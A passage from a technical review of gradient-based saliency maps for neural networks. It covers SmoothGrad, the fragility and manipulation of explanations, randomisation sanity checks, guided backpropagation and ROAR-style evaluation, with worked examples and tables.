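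The grouping is to be expected, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is supposed to match, so they will agree if the network's derivatives are roughly right. The study is more useful for showing how far apart the groups are, although part of the near-zero correlation probably comes from the butterfly's symmetry. Each state on one wing has a mirror image on the other, with the signs of x and y reversed. The derivative of the future x with respect to the present x is the same for both states, so multiplying it by the present x gives opposite signs, and the correlation with the plain gradient largely cancels.

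Their other main result, about the network itself, is that its explanations matched the references least well inside the wings, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. This is plausible, and a useful warning against treating accuracy as proof that a network has learned the right relationships. The evidence is not entirely clear-cut, though, because forecast error was only weakly related to the local geometry, with a rank correlation of 0.23. They also measured agreement by the angle between the explanation and the reference, and a small angle is easier to get where one direction dominates, as it does near the crossing.

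### Sensitivities in weather forecasting

Meteorologists were using gradients long before anyone proposed them as explanations of neural networks. An adjoint model calculates how a feature of a forecast, such as the wind energy in a region, depends on every value in the initial state. This is the same quantity as a sensitivity map. Forecasters want the gradient itself, because errors in the initial state are often small and they need to know which will grow.

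Higgs and colleagues review several studies that calculated such gradients for AI weather models. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network for global forecasts, to correct the initial conditions, which reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. An attribution would have helped little, because the task was to find small changes that improve the forecast.

Weather researchers can also check a network's gradients against physics-based adjoint models, a test that image classification lacks. For the cyclone Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model's gradients and an adjoint model highlighted the same narrow band of moisture as the main source of the storm's intensification. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact, and so described the network correctly, but overestimated the effect of moisture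 by a factor of about ten and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts. The network itself therefore misrepresented how the atmosphere responds to small changes.

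## Noisy gradients and the remedy of averaging

A gradient can also be large where the output hardly varies. For example, the two outliers that Baehrens and colleagues added to their training data disturbed nearby gradients more than nearby predictions.

Suppose, for example, that the class probability rises with feature a at a steady slope of 0.5, and that an outlier adds a Gaussian dent with a depth of 0.1 and a width of 0.1. The prediction is off by at most 0.1, but the dent's steep sides change the slope by 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 from the outlier. The slope becomes 1.11 on one side and −0.11 on the other, so the explanation there has the wrong sign. A dent of the same depth but half the width would still change the prediction by at most 0.1, but its largest effect on the slope would double.

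The average that Baehrens and colleagues suggested covers a box around the point. With one feature and a box from a − r to a + r, it is

[p(a + r) − p(a − r)] / 2r,

which is the finite-step formula that Klimasauskas had used in 1991. With r = 0.5, the dent changes the result by only about 0.00003 at the points where it had changed the slope by 0.61. The right size for the box is harder to determine. It has to be wider than the dent but narrower than any real structure, and a box as large as the triangle in their toy problem would blend its three sides together.

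They also pointed out that the error near an outlier is in the model, not the gradient. The original gradient correctly describes the distorted model, while the average describes a model without the distortion. A chemist would probably prefer the average, but someone trying to find the distortion needs the original gradient.

### Gradients in deep networks

Gradient noise in a deep network affects more than a few outliers, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this using a simple network with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer. They calculated its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise,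 and the derivative at one input gave hardly any information about the derivative at the next.

They explained this by counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Suppose two inputs each activate half of the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then each layer halves the share of paths that the two derivatives have in common, and after L layers their correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for 10 layers.

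Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation fall much more slowly. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which keeps the values in a layer on a standard scale, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a 100-layer network of this kind, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how much weight each layer's own output gets.

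This is limited evidence about saliency maps. The formula applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. The formula also assumes that the two inputs share only a quarter of the units in each layer, whereas an image and a slightly brighter copy probably share far more. The result makes rapidly changing gradients plausible, but testing whether they occur in practice requires a trained network.

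### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at a trained image network. They moved an image such a small distance in a random direction that the result looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point, and proposed the following method:

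1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score for every copy.
3. Average the n gradients.

SmoothGrad is the 2010 box average with a Gaussian instead of a box and a random sample instead of every point. Smilkov and colleagues cited Baehrens and colleagues for the idea of sensitivity maps. The appendix to that 2010 paper had come close to addressing fluctuating derivatives as a cause of noisy maps, but Smilkov and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so directly.

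Smilkov et al. recommended adding noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. This is consistent with the statistics of averaging. Random error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so another 50 samples would remove only about 30% of the remaining error.

Noise of 10% moves an image with 150,000 inputs between 0 and 1 by a distance of about 39. This is ten times as far as changing every input by 0.01, the step used in the earlier calculation for adversarial examples. The noisy copies are visibly grainy, so the average covers many more images than those indistinguishable from the original, which were the reason for averaging.

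The evidence for SmoothGrad was mainly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. SmoothGrad also seemed better at separating the evidence for two objects in the same picture. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against. By "coherent" they meant, for example, that the highlights fall on the object and not the background, so a correct map of a network that relies on the background would have looked incoherent.

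### The gradient of a blurred function

The signed average has an exact meaning. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε of width σ, which is a blurred version of f. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε).

Sarpong and Commey therefore describe signed SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of a smoothed model.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) is a straight line with a small ripple. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine term by exp(−(100σ)²/2). For σ = 0.05 this factor is about 0.000004, so the averaged slope stays between 0.99996 and 1.00004, and the averaged function is practically the line x.

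That is the result with infinitely many samples. The individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 samples has a random error of about 1, as large as the slope it estimates. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

The identity no longer holds if one drops the signs before averaging. Add a second input to the example, so that the function becomes x + 0.1 sin(100x) + 3y:

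| Quantity averaged | Value for x | Value for y |
|---|---|---|
| Signed derivative | 1 | 3 |
| Absolute derivative | 6.4 | 3 |
| Squared derivative | 51 | 9 |

The blurred function is x + 3y, and only the first row contains its derivatives. In the other two rows, the ripple no longer cancels out, and x ranks above y. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't cause this problem. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, but the original formula averages signed derivatives. A related method, VarGrad, uses the variance of the derivative, which is 50 for x and 0 for y. It is designed to highlight inputs whose gradient is unstable.

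### When a ripple counts as noise

The clean map explains the blurred function, so its usefulness depends on when that function is a good substitute for the original. Starting from x = 0 in the one-input example, one can compare what the two slopes predict with what actually happens:

| Change in x | Actual change in f | Predicted by the gradient (11) | Predicted by the averaged slope (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
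| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.949 | 11 | 1 |

The ripple repeats every 0.063. For much shorter steps, the plain gradient is right and the averaged slope is too small by a factor of 11. For much longer steps, the plain gradient is useless. So the ripple is noise for changes of 1 but the main effect for changes of 0.001. The small scale matters for image networks because changes too faint to see can alter their decisions.

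Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in their maps reflected how the network classifies images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how the pixels of a training image influence a later prediction, still describes this as uncertain. It uses SmoothGrad with much the same settings (5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples). The derivatives are correct either way, but it is unclear how much their fluctuations matter for a decision. The answer may differ between networks, since Mehrpanah and colleagues found that some predictions depend on individual pixels.

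In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) measured the tradeoff in smoothing by training networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and comparing their maps for the same test image. The two networks' SmoothGrad maps were more alike than their plain gradient maps, but smoothing also moved each map away from its own network's gradient. In Ye and Farnia's theory, as the noise level σ rises, the upper limit on how much a map can depend on a single training example falls, while the upper limit on its distance from the plain gradient grows in proportion to σ.

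Ye and Farnia conclude that debugging a misclassification requires a map close to the original gradient, whereas learning about the world from a network requires a map that doesn't depend on the accidents of training. This is a sensible way to choose σ, but they measure fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient, so smoothing is bound to reduce it even if the smoothed map better predicts the effect of realistic changes. Stability alone isn't enough either, because extremely strong noise brings their limit on instability close to zero but may also blur away everything the network learned.

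### Similar images with different maps

When gradients change rapidly, two nearly identical images can also have very different maps. Even min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, has this property, and a ReLU network can compute it as a − ReLU(a − b).

| Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) |

The inputs differ by 0.01 in each coordinate and the output is the same, but the first map shows only a as relevant and the second only b.

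Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found the same effect in image networks. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and three methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so this mostly affects readers who care about individual pixels. Changes designed to alter the map had a far larger effect. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest of the three to alter.

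Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change to an image could give it almost any chosen map. In one example, a picture of a dog had the map of a cat. They tested six methods on 100 images each. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs typically changed by around 0.001.

Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. In the min(a, b) example, this surface is a line with a right-angled corner at a = b, and the two inputs lie on either side of the corner.

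Ghorbani and colleagues stressed that these results don't show that the maps are wrong. Each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity differs greatly between similar images. Baehrens and colleagues defended gradients near an outlier in the same way. The defence is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor much if a trace of camera noise can change which part of a scan the explanation highlights.

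### Smoothing the network

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed to round off the corners. They replaced each ReLU with the softplus function,

(1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)),

which is close to a ReLU when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. They proved that the largest possible change in the direction of the gradient is proportional to β and to the distance moved along the surface. In their experiments, a β of about 1 worked well, and lowering β recovered the original map from a manipulated image. Only the calculation of the map uses the softplus network, so the predictions stay the same.

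For a network with a single layer, using softplus activations is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and nearly Gaussian noise. This equivalence isn't guaranteed for deeper networks, but the two methods produced similar maps. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. Maps from both methods were also much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed maps, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing.

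Smoothing with β = 1 removes the misleading difference between the two maps of min(a, b). They become about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so both show that both inputs matter. But at a = 1, b = 3 the smoothed map is (0.88, 0.12), which shows a false sensitivity to b, since small changes to b there have no effect on the original function.

Training can also make the network itself smoother. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps by adding noise to the training images, and the best-looking maps by adding noise both during training and when making the map. After such training, the plain gradient explains the same smoother network that makes the predictions.

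More recent results show that stability depends on how it is measured. Bhusal and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added noise to the image, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Part of the reason may be that a robust network's output changes less, so the same change in the map looks larger by comparison. They addressed this by also smoothing the feature maps inside the network, which reduces abrupt changes in its internal representations and in the gradient.

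*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses randomised smoothing to certify individual pixels of a map. This guarantees that no change to the image below a certain overall size can alter the certified part, even if the change comes from a method of manipulation nobody has thought of yet. However, the certificate covers only the map's stability, so a certified map could still highlight pixels that have little to do with the decision.

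## Networks with randomised weights or labels

A saliency map can be clean and stable without depending on anything its network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and then making the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the old one was not evidence of what the network had learned. The two popular methods that did badly both use guided backpropagation.

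### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. At each ReLU, it combines the gradient's rule with the deconvolutional network's, so it passes back a signal from the layer above only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. For the score ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), where a and b are both positive, the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). The map therefore omits b, although raising b lowers the score as fast as raising a increases it.

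Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses the last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of its responses across the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one filter responds with 3 in the top left and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds with 2 in the bottom right and has a weight of −0.4. The totals are 1.5 and −0.8, so the map highlights only the top left. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

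### The two tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until they had replaced them all. They made a new map at every stage and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. They randomised the largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

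In the second test, on the digits and clothing, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They wrote that if doctors' diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations couldn't have been about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

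They used four measures of similarity:

- Rank correlation with signs orders the pixels from the most negative to the most positive value and compares the two orders.
- Rank correlation without signs does the same with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of the two maps in small windows.
- The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the directions of edges in each part of a map, and the measure is the correlation between the two records.

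The signs can greatly change the rank correlation between two maps. For example, (1, −2, 3) and (−1, 2, −3) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without them. To check the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

### Results by method

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
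| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed visibly, but still covered most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | – |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Shape remained, signed correlation near zero | Signs changed, shape remained |

In another example, an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the same network with random weights, so a doctor would have learned nothing from it about how the trained network estimates age.

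The paper's claim that some methods are "independent" of both the model and the training data is a little too strong, because guided backpropagation did change visibly when the labels were shuffled. Grad-CAM's success is also less clear than the table suggests, since its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, but it shows that whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure.

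### Edges and bright pixels

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network, yet its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline could easily mistake the bird's edges for an explanation of the network's decision.

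Even a single random filter can produce this effect. In a simple example, a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and a filter computes 0.7 times each pixel minus 0.4 times its right neighbour. The score is the sum of the responses after a ReLU. In the uniform parts, the responses are positive, so each pixel's derivative is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, except at the two ends of the row. Where 1 meets 3, the response is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The derivatives of the two pixels at the edge are therefore −0.4 and 0.7, so the edge is visible in the gradient even though the filter was not trained to detect edges. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same result for 3 × 3 filters and suggested that a similar principle might apply to deeper networks.

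Integrated Gradients and gradient times input kept the bird visible for a different reason. They multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a black baseline, so black pixels get zero even in a random network, while bright pixels usually get large values of either sign. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors, the results still looked like the images.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network, the maps then looked random from about the third step of randomisation, and their SSIM with the original maps was roughly half that of the version with the multiplication. For a network that rated the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed immediately. Such a network represents each word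 as a long list of numbers, and researchers usually add up the attributions over the list, so the effects of the multiplication largely cancel.

Integrated Gradients does depend on the network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passes the first test if one keeps the signs. But the visible shape comes mostly from the image, so a user who sees only absolute values is unlikely to notice that the network is random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at the map both with and without the multiplication.

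### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A few months before these tests, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the method's map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained.

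The argument concerns a small patch of the image. A random filter is active on the patch only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction, so the sum of the active filters resembles the patch. The backward pass multiplies each active filter by its weight in the next layer. In the ordinary gradient, half of these weights are negative, so the filters cancel out and the resemblance is lost. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the resemblance remains.

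With 256 filters and all weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the sums come out as follows:

| Method | Expected component along the patch | Random spread in any one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 41 | 8 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 11 |
| Deconvolutional network without pooling | 0 | 11 |

A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 dimensions, so the random part doesn't hide the image. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch with about 150,000 dimensions. With 4,096 hidden units, the expected component along the image would be about 650 and the total random part about 12,000. Nie and colleagues did get only noise from such a network. They also found that adding max-pooling makes the deconvolutional network start to reproduce the image, because pooling mostly selects active filters.

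In a trained network, the filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, and patches without these patterns drop out of the map. The map is then a partial copy of the image, which is why it seems to show the parts that matter to the network. The trained filters do determine what stays, but this selection has little to do with the class. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the layers above them, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. It also barely changed when a faint adversarial pattern made the network classify a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat.

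The plain gradient changed a lot in the adversarial example. Over 10,000 images, its maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed much more than guided backpropagation's did. Part of that difference is probably noise, because the maps for two classes also differed widely in an untrained network.

### What passing the tests means

A sensitivity map must pass both tests to explain what a network has learned, but passing them doesn't show that the map is correct. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would also pass.

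The plain gradient passes the weight test almost by definition. For a linear classifier, it consists of the weights, so changing them changes the map. A gradient that is large for a suppressor variable, or zero for a decisive input, would also change with the weights, so passing the test does not answer the earlier objections to gradient maps. The 2010 mimic for handwritten digits would probably pass the label test, because shuffled labels change its averages, even though its pictures hardly depended on the particular support vector machine.

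Researchers can also design a method to pass the randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) modifies gradient times input by letting the classes compete for pixels. A pixel with a positive value for the chosen class stays on the map only if no other class gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, only one or two pixels in a thousand stay, so the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora had a good reason for the competition, since a pixel that supports every class doesn't explain the choice of one. They also argued that much of the map survives in a trained network because the chosen class has a much higher score. But a blank map for a random network doesn't show that the pixels kept for a trained network are the right ones.

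### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. For an MNIST image, a map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too, since the background is empty. The two maps can then be similar even if the method is sensitive to the network. Most ImageNet photographs similarly have one main object in the centre.

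In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore added tasks for which the trained network should ignore part of the image:

- Half of the digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to detect the deletion.
- Some digits had an extra rectangle or circle next to them. One network had to name the added shape and another the digit.
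- Two small photographs appeared together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Yona and Greenfeld's examples show clear differences between trained and random networks for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. In the espresso example, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. They concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient, and that they may be too easy to pass to be very useful.

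The experiments refute the idea that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They fit the analysis by Nie and colleagues quite well, since a network trained to ignore baboons can learn filters that drop most of the baboon from the partial copy. They don't justify using the method on the bone X-rays, where the maps were the same with and without training. Someone with a single map can't tell whether it depends on training. The evidence consists of example images, without similarity scores over a whole test set, and the photograph network was right only about 77% of the time.

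### Noise and the order of the layers

Binder and colleagues raised two more technical problems. Several of them, including Binder, had an interest in the outcome because they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also scored badly when the top layers were randomised. Their arguments do not depend on that interest, though.

The first problem is that noise improves a method's score. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.5. Adding independent noise with three times the map's variance to each lowers the correlation to 0.125. The method now scores as more sensitive to the network, although its maps have only become worse. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its explanations.

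The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of large and small inputs, with the large ones ten times the size of the small ones. When the large inputs' total contribution is positive, the small inputs' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a network with skip connections, randomising a single layer sometimes barely changed the class scores, so even a perfect explanation should barely have changed.

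Binder and colleagues were also puzzled that another kind of test gave nearly the opposite ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred ones and measured how far the class probability fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified patches with more influence than those identified by the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This is weaker support for guided backpropagation than it seems, because a map that partly copies the image marks the object's edges, and blurring these would harm most networks' predictions whether or not the map depends on the class.

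They concluded that the tests should show only whether randomisation affects the map. That seems right. The finding about the bone X-rays would still stand, but the methods that pass could not be ranked by how quickly their maps change.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the rankings. In one version of the test, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomised the network from the bottom layer up. With less noise in the maps, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad looked less sensitive to the weights than before. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

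Their other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how varied the values in each map are, using the entropy of their histogram, and calculates

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before.

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more complex. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on all tasks, and on some, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random attributions.

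This measure may have the opposite bias. If a map is already noisy for the trained network, its entropy cannot rise much. Guided backpropagation, by contrast, reproduces the image in more detail for a random network than for a trained one, which could raise the entropy without making the map a better explanation.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave stable scores under tiny disturbances and different scores under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and it wasn't the best of the three in any of 16 settings. The new versions reached at most 0.74, so none of them is very reliable. All the explanation methods, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat with the weights, so they all passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. Used that way, the test also needs a rule for how much change is enough.

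Researchers still use randomisation tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists them as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises the network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. In its example comparing pictures of a bee and a fly, the map lost its structure after the first randomised layer in both the top-down and bottom-up tests. This agreement answers part of the criticism of top-down randomisation.

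*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after randomisation. Noise would still raise this score. The results come from a single batch of 32 pet photographs.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather and climate models, randomises all the weights at once, using five different sets of random numbers. It adds a control by comparing the maps from both the trained and the random network with the input itself. If both maps closely follow the input temperature field, they may resemble each other because of the input, which comparing only the two maps can't reveal.

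## Images in which the deciding feature is known

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it marks the right pixels. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption behind most uses of gradient maps, that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They tested it first on ordinary image collections and then on images they had built so that they knew which part decided the class. The toxicophore ranking of 2010 had also compared gradients with a known answer, but that answer came from chemistry rather than from the classifier.

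### Removing pixels and retraining

The experiment on ordinary images builds on ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). Removal tests without retraining are hard to interpret, because the network has never seen images with so many pixels missing. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 64%, so most of the information was still there.

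ROAR therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (from 10% to 90% of them) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A low accuracy means that the map found informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues did this for ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), with five training runs per setting. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and with an edge detector. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels:

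| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Removing the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest did less harm than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did even worse, but squaring the gradients before averaging them made it one of the best methods.

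The worse-than-random results are partly explained by the signs of the values. Of the first four gradient-based maps in the table, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad kept their signs, so the 10% of pixels that survived were those with the most negative values. These values are often among the largest in size, so if size is what matters, the test left some of the most important pixels in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the plain gradients, which ranks pixels by size much as the 2013 saliency maps did, the result was still poor but slightly better than random, so "worse than random" applies only to the signed version.

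### What the new network measures

The map explains the original network, but the network in step 3 has been retrained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

ROAR measures how much information is left in the data, so an input can score badly even though the original model depended on it. An artificial example in the ROAR paper shows this. It has 16 inputs, of which four contain the signal, and all 16 contain a shared disturbance. When the 12 inputs without the signal were removed first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until removal reached the four informative inputs. The paper presents this as evidence for retraining, since the 12 inputs contain no signal. But those inputs are suppressor variables, which the original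 linear model uses to cancel the disturbance. The retrained model can cancel it with the remaining four inputs alone.

Another problem is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can make up for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found on CIFAR-10 that smoothing a map was enough to bring its ROAR result close to those of two methods with smoother maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the texture of the maps.

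The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Suppose a map correctly marks the wings of birds and the wheels of cars. Removing them leaves wing-shaped and wheel-shaped holes that a new network can learn to recognise. Its accuracy stays high, so the map scores badly even though it is correct. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak of class information strongly affects the results. Random removal leaves no shapes that reveal the class, so the leak might also help explain why plain gradients scored worse than random removal.

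Rong and colleagues proposed a replacement called ROAD (remove and debias). According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD hides the shape of the gaps by filling them with noisy interpolation instead of a fixed colour. It also skips the retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. Researchers still use it; for example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

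### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

Shah and colleagues pointed out that ROAR looks only at the top of a ranking, whereas their assumption compares the top with the bottom. Their version, DiffROAR, ranks pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score. It then makes two altered copies of the data set. One keeps only the top-ranked k% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked k%, with all other pixels set to zero. After training a new network on each copy, they calculated

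DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If the top pixels give 70% and the bottom pixels 60%, the result is +10 points. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

| Images | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
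| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Fully connected | Near zero for most k | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
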